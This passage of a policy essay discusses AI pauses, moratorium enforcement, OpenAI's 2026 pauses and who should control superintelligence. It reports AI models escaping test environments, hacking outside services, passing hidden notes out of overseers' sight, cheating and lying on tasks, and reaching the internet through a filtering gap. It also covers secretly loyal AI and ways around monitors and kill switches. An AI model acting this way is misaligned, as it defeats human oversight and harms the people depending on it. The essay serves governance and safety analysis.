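A national moratorium binds every developer in the country while the law stands, but not developers abroad. MIRI estimates that the American government would therefore have about six months before it had to lift its moratorium, persuade other countries to join, or let one of them build superintelligence first.

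A moratorium can also go wrong in ways that a company's pause can't. Laws on dangerous technology often exempt national security. Bostrom warns that such an exemption would shift AI work from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public scrutiny and perhaps less competent alignment research. The shift would also give the most capable AI to people who already command soldiers, making a coup easier. Without the exemption, the work might move abroad or underground. A badly written law could add paperwork and slow useful products while the dangerous research continued.

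A government could also pause too early. If nothing happens, voters may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need more. Even a call for a pause that everyone ignores can discredit the people who made it, if no catastrophe follows. That loss of credibility matters, but it is a weak reason to keep quiet about a danger, and Bostrom accepts that a failed call might still bring in more money for safety research.

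Officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons will probably lift it when those reasons no longer apply. Politicians who owe their seats to a movement against AI will find it harder to lift, because their supporters may regard superintelligence itself as shameful.

A government could instead allow AGI once it meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough. The dispute over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own threshold supports his doubt. Still, even a vague standard would require a developer to produce some evidence before going ahead. A moratorium also needs some such standard if it is ever to end.

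### An international prohibition

States could also pause together. A modest agreement would suit a close race, where neither side can safely pause alone. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, both governments might suspend large training runs until an agreed date, and inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

A full prohibition would cover all frontier development, with no military exemption and, if it worked, no laxer country for the work to move to. But a state might sign and then cheat, or accuse another of cheating and start a conflict. Loose enforcement would let AI development continue in the least cooperative countries, and the surveillance needed for strict enforcement could outlast the ban.

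Restarting after a pause is also dangerous. If developers stop training frontier models but manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the first training run after the pause will be far larger than the last one before it. Computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year on the figures used earlier, and Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At those rates, a developer could restart with about 56 times as much effective computing power after a two-year pause, and about 24,000 times as much after five years. Without a pause, the same growth would have come in steps, and people could have learned from each one.

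These figures overstate the jump, because researchers need large training runs to find out which algorithms work at scale. But the problem would remain even under MIRI's draft, which restricts research on algorithms while allowing factories to keep making chips.

### How a pause becomes permanent

Bostrom also worries that a pause meant to be short will never end. One possible cause is a common weakness of will. Someone who has resolved to go swimming may stand at the edge of the cold water and keep putting it off, because people give far more weight to unpleasant things that are about to happen. A regulator might likewise postpone each launch when its date arrived.

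A pause could also become permanent without any weakness. The people in charge are seldom very old or very sick, and a healthy person loses little by waiting. Each group of officials could reasonably delay the launch for a few decades, then hand over to a new group with the same reasons to wait. Bostrom expects that competition would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body that can choose the date. This means the agreements that can best stop a race are also the most likely to become permanent.

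The risk that a halt becomes permanent counts less against it the more dangerous a launch would be. Suppose a halt would lower the launch risk from 20% to 1%, but there is a probability q that nobody ever lifts it. The chance of a successful launch is then 0.99(1 − q), compared with 80% without the halt, so the halt improves the odds only if q is below about 19%. If the launch risk starts at 90% instead, the halt improves the odds if q is below about 90%. Both calculations treat never launching as a total loss, which is too harsh, since people could still live well without superintelligence. But they explain why people who think disaster is almost certain hardly worry about a permanent halt.

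### The case for a long halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses guiding the transition.

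A milder version of this proposal has much wider support. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". That makes it a pause rather than a ban, but only just, because the quoted conditions don't specify how to measure consensus or who would declare it.

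Scher and colleagues describe how such a prohibition could work. It was not the first attempt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The argument for MIRI's newer draft runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity and probably kill everyone.
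2. Developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence.
3. Nobody can predict how much training makes an AI dangerous, so a halt has to begin well before that point.
4. If only the cautious stop, the others will carry on, so the halt has to cover every country.
5. Alignment may take decades to solve, so the halt has to be able to last that long.

The claim that developers are not on track rests largely on their failure to solve easier problems. Users could still trick the best models of 2025 into breaking their rules, and the models cheated on tasks and lied about it despite their makers' efforts. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get help with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard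 hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

That is fast progress on the behaviour OpenAI measured. But OpenAI designed the second test around an attack it already knew about, so passing it is weak evidence that OpenAI can prevent other kinds of failure. OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

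Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for some delay, but not for decades. If the launch risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, which counts only people now alive, gives a wait of just under five years at today's death rate. The impersonal model gives about 22 years if the background hazard is 0.1% a year. So someone who puts the risk at 10% has to give future generations a lot of weight to want a halt of decades. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to, because they think the risk is much higher, and at a starting risk of 99% even the basic person-affecting model gives a wait of 16 years.

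Another objection is that a short pause would be enough, because early AGI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve the problem may be too capable to be safe. They admit that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they wouldn't risk everyone's life on it.

They disagree most sharply with Bostrom about when to stop. He would go on to AGI and pause there, whereas they want to stop before anyone trains an AI that could do most AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres.

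Bostrom's plan is better only if a developer can contain a finished AGI while studying it. In 2026 OpenAI failed several times to contain much weaker models. It learned a great deal from those failures, as Bostrom expects developers to do when they work on real systems. But if containment fails once with AGI, there may be no chance to apply the lesson. Developers should therefore be able to contain their strongest existing models before they train stronger ones, even if the longest pause comes later.

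### What inspectors would have to check

MIRI's draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, which is already over the limit, and the best models of 2026 are far beyond it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size passes the limit in less than three hours.

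To enforce such limits, inspectors would have to find out several things:

- **Where existing chips are.** Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and police agencies search for them using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations won't do, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.
- **Where new chips go.** This is easier, because only a few companies can make them.
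- **What the chips are doing.** Inspectors have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. For now they would need continuous physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do part of the job.
- **What researchers are working on.** Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

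Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, they would take a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the prohibited level. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the lower limit quickly, but not the higher one.

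That protection weakens if algorithms keep improving. If their efficiency triples each year, then after four years the same 16 chips could do in nine days what once took them two years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which might be impossible and would certainly be oppressive. This is the main reason for restricting research, which Scher and colleagues say they would rather not do.

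Research is also the hardest thing to check. A data centre draws a lot of electricity, but a researcher needs only a laptop to write down a new idea. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes checking easier, but just a few of them could make a similar advance and keep it secret.

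Inspection can't stop a state that openly leaves the agreement. If it still has its chips, it might build superintelligence before other states can react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other states a decade or more of warning, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips and to rely on sanctions and, if those fail, on action to disrupt the project. The agreement would then depend on the threat of sabotage, though inspections would provide more information about the target than spy satellites do.

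They accept that their monitoring could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse because, without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is persuasive if the halt works, but if it fails, the surveillance might remain while whoever cheated gets superintelligence.

A fixed suspension of a few months would need far less. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the largest data centres were not training, because a small hidden cluster could achieve little in that time. Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for their full agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These would also be the natural preparation for a short suspension.

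### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The pauses that developers announced in 2026 were voluntary, and OpenAI's are the best documented. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). For months beforehand, the agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part (Fortune, 2026). In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admits that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities and describes its new defences.

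In early August, OpenAI ran into a separate problem with Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. The framework then required OpenAI to slow down.

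The table lists what OpenAI stopped. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Until each kind of work met new controls |
| Summer | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
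| Summer | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Possible Critical hacking ability | Release began on 3 September |
| 20 September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |

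These decisions delayed frontier research and added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety. No regulator ordered the company to act, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI told the administration voluntarily.

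But the pauses were short, and smaller training runs and product work continued throughout. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after warning that it might have reached the Critical threshold, though it kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's scenarios, an 11-day pause would lower a launch risk of 30% only to about 29%. That comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was repairing particular weaknesses rather than trying to solve alignment, but it suggests that these pauses fell far short of the ones the launch-date models recommend.

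The September incident is the most instructive because OpenAI detected the problem quickly but failed to stop it promptly. An internal model that had been asked to identify someone from a blog post found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up web addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion, and it continued for about two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that after its most serious alerts, staff should halt the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, though this alert may not have fallen under that rule.

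OpenAI then used the pause to test copies of its defences against teams of its own agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but that it found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, cut frontier training off from the live internet and resumed training on 1 October.

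Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

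By then many people in the industry were calling for a slower pace. After the July attack, several leading safety experts signed a public letter asking countries to coordinate their pacing, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that laboratories and countries should start building tools for that coordination. Amodei's appeal in September won support from rival chief executives, but the accord their companies signed at the White House sets no limit on speed.

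Nobody took the step the experts had asked for, and each company kept the power to decide when to stop and start again. Amodei's later promise of a 14-day wait improves on OpenAI's pauses in one respect, because it doesn't depend on something going wrong first.

### What has to exist beforehand

A pause that begins only after an accident is no use if the first serious accident is fatal, so someone has to choose the trigger in advance. OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and concluded only on 1 September that Astra had it. If its framework had required proof, the work could have gone on at full speed for another 25 days. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about its threshold for AI research but counted its newest released model as below that threshold. A trigger should put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt leads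 to a pause.

Such a trigger will cause false alarms, and Bostrom fears that too many of them could make people stop taking pauses seriously. That is a reason to make the first response small. A company might halt one training run for a few days while it investigates, and a government might act only if the investigation doesn't resolve the concern.

A company shouldn't be able to change the trigger for a pause when its model gets close to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to revise its framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds. The old framework didn't adequately cover dangers during training, so the revision may well make it stricter. But a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to loosen its rules. It would be safer if changes that weakened a threshold took effect only after a delay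 and an outside review.

Somebody also needs the authority to invoke a pause. Inside a company, staff on duty at night need to be able to end a training run without asking the people whose work they are interrupting. They also need a working switch, and the company can find out whether it works only by practising. Longer pauses threaten revenue, so the chief executive shouldn't decide on them alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group "may" review the company's judgements, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, but this wording doesn't require a review. A government needs an official who already has the legal power to stop a training run, because an emergency could be over before a legislature passes a law.

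The means of checking have to be ready too. Evaluators such as METR should have the right to test repairs before training restarts. They could have done so in September if OpenAI had waited for them. Between states, inspectors need to practise telling idle data centres from busy ones while the stakes are low. If they first try it during a crisis, neither side will have much reason to believe them.

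Developers and treaty drafters have worked out the conditions for resuming less than any other part of a pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI will keep its own frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't specified which safeguards.

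MIRI's conditions for ending a long halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These are sensible aims, but reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether the world had met them, and officials who preferred to wait would always find a reason to say it hadn't.

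Resuming in steps, rather than through a single decision, could make this less likely. An agreement could set dates on which its members must either raise the limit on training by a small, fixed factor or publish the evidence that persuaded them not to. If they raised it from 10²⁴ operations to 3 × 10²⁴, and nothing went wrong during a year of inspection, they could raise it again. Developers would then encounter more capable AI gradually, instead of all at once with years of accumulated chips, and members would have to justify each delay. If a step revealed a danger, the members could return to the previous limit, though they would also have to control every copy of the model that had revealed it.

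## Who should control superintelligence, and which bargains are possible only beforehand

A pause delays superintelligence but doesn't settle who will control it. With most technologies that question can wait, because courts can break up a company that becomes too powerful and voters can remove a government. But courts and voters can do this only while they have more power than the people they are restraining, and whoever controls superintelligence could use it to overpower them.

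Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which the first project to build superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It could then give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. The essay calls this speculative, and Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, also at Forethought, doubt one part of it, that the first to expand into space could shut everyone else out. Their *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* gives a chance of about 85% that growth in space brings the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and only about 5% that it brings a decisive advantage.

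Even a smaller lead could make control hard to reassign. Rulers have always had to share some of their wealth and power to get the help they need. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the wider elite or the public. The regime could then keep more of the country's output and control its citizens more closely.

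### How a small group could take power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will obey him and officials who will keep the country running afterwards. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove this obstacle, so that a very small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

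- Political or military leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- Senior people in a project or a government keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they can take control.

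Exclusive access is probably the most immediate of these dangers, because companies already use models that nobody outside them has seen. Today's models couldn't enable anyone to take over a country, but if companies are still keeping their best models to themselves when much stronger ones arrive, their leaders will have the head start that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Governments may be harder to watch than companies. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Torges expects governments to use AI most in the army, intelligence services and police, where their powers already face the fewest checks. Companies can't supervise these uses, and legislatures mostly can't see them.

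Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, which might mean giving a legislature and the courts the same AI as the president. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

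Buying robots from several companies protects an army against secret loyalties only if the loyal robots would stop the disloyal ones, and only if the companies didn't all start from the same model. Suppose an army buys all its robots from one company, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has given them a secret loyalty. If it buys equal numbers from three companies instead, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that most of its robots are disloyal falls to 0.7%, but the chance that some of them are disloyal rises to 14%.

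When AI does the work of soldiers and officials, somebody also has to decide when it should refuse an order. Davidson warns in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* that such decisions will affect who holds power and whether the rule of law survives. An AI that always obeys may help a president carry out a coup, but one that refuses whenever its developer's rules tell it to lets a private company overrule an elected government. Torges would have legislators set rules for government AI, with separate written specifications and oversight by other branches of government. That seems better than leaving the decision to the president or the company, though it wouldn't help if one party controlled every branch.

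These safeguards must be in place before the AI they restrain. A legislature can refuse to fund an automated army that answers to one person, but once that person has the army, the legislature would have to ask him to give it up.

### A bargain between rivals who don't know who will win

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. He called this ignorance a veil. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people are now partly behind such a veil, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence, where or when. Rivals might therefore agree today to share gains that the winner would later refuse to share.

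Suppose five equally strong rivals are racing for superintelligence and the winner takes everything. Each has a 20% chance of winning. They could instead agree that each will get 20%, whoever wins. Most people benefit less from extra wealth the more they already have, and we can represent this by making utility equal to the square root of the share. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45. A 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × 1, or 0.20, so all five should take the deal.

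Bostrom and colleagues think something similar is true of power. Most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power.

The bargain gets harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. With the square-root utility, a rival whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share above p². The table applies this to five rivals. Their combined gain from agreeing is whatever remains after each receives the smallest share it would accept.

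| Chances of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest shares of all five, added up | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| Leader 60%, others 10% each | 36% | 40% | 60% |
| Leader 90%, others 2.5% each | 81% | 81% | 19% |
| Leader certain to win | 100% | 100% | nothing |

Once everyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, a selfish front-runner has nothing to gain from a deal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. American officials who think this makes victory nearly certain would offer China very little. But the heads of American companies are much less sure which of them will win, so a bargain among companies may be possible for longer than one between countries.

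Sharing the prize could also make the race itself safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, consider the case of two equal teams, with µ = 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability. If the winner takes everything, losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the loser instead gets 20%, then with square-root utility winning is worth √0.8, or 0.89, and losing is worth half that, 0.45. This lowers e to 0.5, and both teams choose complete safety. If both teams' capabilities are public, the same split has a smaller but still large effect, lowering the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

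Not everyone would want this bargain. Someone who cares most about being richer or more powerful than others gets little from an equal share. The heads of state and company founders who would have to sign it may also be more willing to gamble than most of the people they would be bargaining for, so the case for it is weaker for them than for ordinary citizens.

### How much sharing is enough

People outside the race to build superintelligence would share the danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence goes wrong, she may die with everyone else, so fairness requires that she also benefit if it goes well. Nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, so any compensation for the risk has to come in the futures where she survives.

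Giving everyone a good income could be cheap if the economy grew enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, at 2018 population levels, 5% of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year once output reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. At the growth rates of the past century, six doublings of output per person would take about two centuries, but some economists expect advanced AI to double the economy every year or even every month.

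If the world gets that rich, whether a donor gives anything at all matters more than how much it gives. A state that could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output would do most of the good available by giving that 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They would extend it to other aims that cost little and that few people oppose, such as better treatment of animals.

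A fair bargain has to include some share of power as well as money. Whoever controls superintelligence could satisfy almost everyone's demands for wealth and hardly notice the cost. But someone who receives $40,000 a year from a ruler she can't remove is dependent on him, because he can stop the payments if she criticizes him, and she has no job to fall back on if AI does all the work.

### Why would the winner pay?

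The main objection to any such bargain is that the winner has no reason to honour it, because no court could enforce it against a company or state that could disarm every army.

How much this matters depends on what the others give up. If all five rivals keep racing and only promise to share, they give up nothing until one of them wins, and the winner might keep even a doubtful promise. But suppose one rival closes its project in return for a promised 20% share, and the winner will keep the promise with probability q. The deal is then worth 0.45q to that rival, and staying in the race is worth 0.20, so it should accept only if q is above 45%, which is a lot to expect of a promise nobody can enforce.

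The parties couldn't safely leave the terms until later, either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost any deal. If only one side had one, the other side's consent would mean very little. They suggest that a deal might then count as valid only if each human party had its own capable AI adviser. Rivals would have to agree on this protection while they could still bargain as equals.

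One proposed answer is joint ownership, the main idea in Bostrom (2025), *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. If foreigners and ordinary citizens hold shares in the winning company from the start, the winner can exclude them only by taking away something they already own, not just by declining to share. Politicians and business leaders at home who also own shares would have a personal reason to defend everyone's property rights, because a government that confiscated foreigners' shares might confiscate theirs next. The argument holds as long as the company and its government need investors and courts. If either the company or the government no longer needs them, the value of the shares depends on its goodwill.

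The owners could therefore keep some physical control. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys with which they regularly signal their consent, and building data centres with a switch that stops them if too few signals arrive. For example, if twelve countries held keys and the machines needed five signals to keep running, eight countries could stop them by withholding theirs. This is stronger than a promise because the winner can't ignore it. But a superintelligence might find a way to fool the switch, and its owner might move a copy to computers without one. The countries would have to notice the danger and use their veto before either happened.

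Another answer is to build the bargain into the AI. All the parties would inspect its training to check that it would refuse to help anyone break the agreement. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Delaney and Taylor propose an extreme version of this idea, in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligence strong enough to enforce a narrow code of law on whatever society grows up around it. They acknowledge that this could lock in mistakes, that identical guardians could all fail in the same way and that the surveillance would be pervasive.

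On Earth, a built-in check would work only if researchers had largely solved the control problem, outsiders could verify the result, and the owner alone could not retrain the AI. But an AI that nobody can retrain is dangerous if its makers got something wrong, so the best arrangement would probably allow retraining with the consent of several parties.

The parties could also trade concessions in stages. A leading American project might give China a few shares and admit some inspectors, and China might close one large data centre in return. They would then repeat the exchange. With ten equal steps, a party cheated at any one of them would lose only about a tenth of what it had agreed to give. After the last step, neither side needs the other's cooperation. If both know which step is last, each has a reason to cheat just before it, and then a reason to cheat one step earlier. Both are more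 likely to cooperate if neither knows which step will be the last and if each receives things it can keep, such as computers on its own soil.

### Five ways to organize control

Bostrom and colleagues judge an arrangement by four kinds of criteria. Efficiency means getting the benefits of superintelligence without a catastrophe, a reckless race or chaos. Allocation concerns who gets the wealth and power. Population concerns which new minds people create and how they treat them. Process concerns whether the people in charge are wise, understand the technology and can act quickly.

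The table compares five arrangements, some of which can be combined. For example, a private company could make a windfall commitment or open itself to foreign investors.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who gains | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private firms | Executives and boards, within the law | Shareholders, customers and tax authorities | They neglect safety in a race, or one firm escapes its rivals and regulators |
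| One national project | The host government | Mainly the host country | Officials use it to seize power, or other states race against it or attack it |
| International consortium | Member states | Members, and others if the members agree | States take too long to set it up, or keep projects of their own |
| Open global investment | Boards, shareholders and the host government | Anyone who can buy shares, and tax authorities | The host government seizes it, or a few people hold most of the votes |
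| Windfall commitment | Whoever already runs the company | The people it promised to pay | The winner doesn't pay |

### One national project

Some Americans want the government to merge the leading companies into a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, find that most of the considerations could count for or against a merger. One project could pool computing power and talent, but bureaucracy might slow it down. Spies would have fewer systems to attack, but one project might have as many separate components to protect as several projects would, and it might provoke larger attacks sooner. Western companies would stop racing each other, but China might speed up in response, unless the American lead became too large to be worth chasing.

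A merger would also leave fewer rivals, which usually lowers the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The risk would fall less if the two remaining rivals were an American and a Chinese state project, because enmity is probably stronger between states than between companies.

Concerns about power weigh more clearly against a single project, which would have no other Western AGI developer to compete with it or expose it and would be closer to a government that already has an army. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging projects would be bad, although they call the overall question very unclear and would rather people worked on improving whichever arrangement comes about. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to keep safety standards high.

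The original Manhattan Project had little democratic oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. This weakens an argument that supporters of a national project might make, that a democratic government answers to voters and a company doesn't. Even if Congress supervised a new project well, the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States would have no vote in it.

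### An international consortium

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that the project should have a monopoly on developing AGI and should make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and that most of the benefit would come from these two features. The essay's main model is Intelsat.

Intelsat gave its member countries votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used its satellites. A second chamber gave each country one vote however much it had invested, and some decisions needed more than a simple majority. The United States dominated at first, and the other members gained influence over time. This suggests a country in the lead will sometimes accept a plan to share control if it starts out in charge. But the United States was giving up influence over telephone and television links, and it could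 easily do without that influence.

Intelsat also had no monopoly. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own network, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched national or regional satellites. An AGI consortium that left national projects running would add one more competitor to the race. Bostrom also doubts that it could keep secrets if its staff came from nearly 200 countries, or that it could work as fast as a company. He thinks the United States and China are very unlikely at present to both close their own projects in favour of a joint one.

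If governments ever became willing to form a consortium, it would be safer and fairer than the alternatives, since there would be nobody left to race and every member would have a say. But negotiating such an organization takes years, so at least a draft of the plan would have to exist before a crisis made governments want it.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's own proposal is closer to what already exists. One or several companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. A foreign government might own up to 20%, for example, even if it was a strategic rival. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. The companies could keep some data centres abroad to make this promise more credible. In his preamble to the paper, Bostrom describes the present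 situation as an imperfect version of this model and says he isn't highly confident in the model.

He argues that it would be fairer than a national project, partly on the basis of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96.

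Open investment would spread ownership better between countries, but an equal national project would spread it better within one. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, and probably an even larger fraction of its shares. If Americans owned a national project equally, no 1% of the world's people could hold more than about 24% of it. Bostrom adds that governments would tax the companies' profits and their shareholders' gains, which would help people who own no shares.

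Votes could be distributed much less equally than profits. In his example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and a special class, which could go to founders, carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only for illustration and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. Still, founders who want to keep control have a strong incentive to choose numbers like these, and a rival government would get little reassurance from shares that could never outvote the founders.

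A stronger argument for the plan is that it keeps the company separate from the government. To misuse superintelligence, a president would need the company's cooperation and a chief executive would have to get past the government. That protection disappears if the two work together. Bostrom expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials stationed inside the company, but closer ties would make each side less able to check the other.

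He leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. Several companies would limit each other's power but leave less time for safety work. Outside investors could buy shares in all of them. They would then care less about which one won and have a reason to oppose a race, but the executives, who usually hold most of their wealth in their own company, would still want to win it.

### Windfall commitments

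A company could also keep its present owners and promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profit, such as half of all profits above 1% of world output. The promise costs almost nothing today because no company earns close to that much, so boards may agree to it more readily now than once their company is earning such profits.

This commitment does well on allocation if the company pays, but it does nothing for the other criteria. It leaves decisions with the people who already make them. It also depends on an accounting figure that the company could keep low by spending its income on more data centres, or by using its best AI itself instead of selling access. A binding contract with named beneficiaries would be better than a public statement, because somebody could sue while courts still had power over the company.

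### New minds and fast decisions

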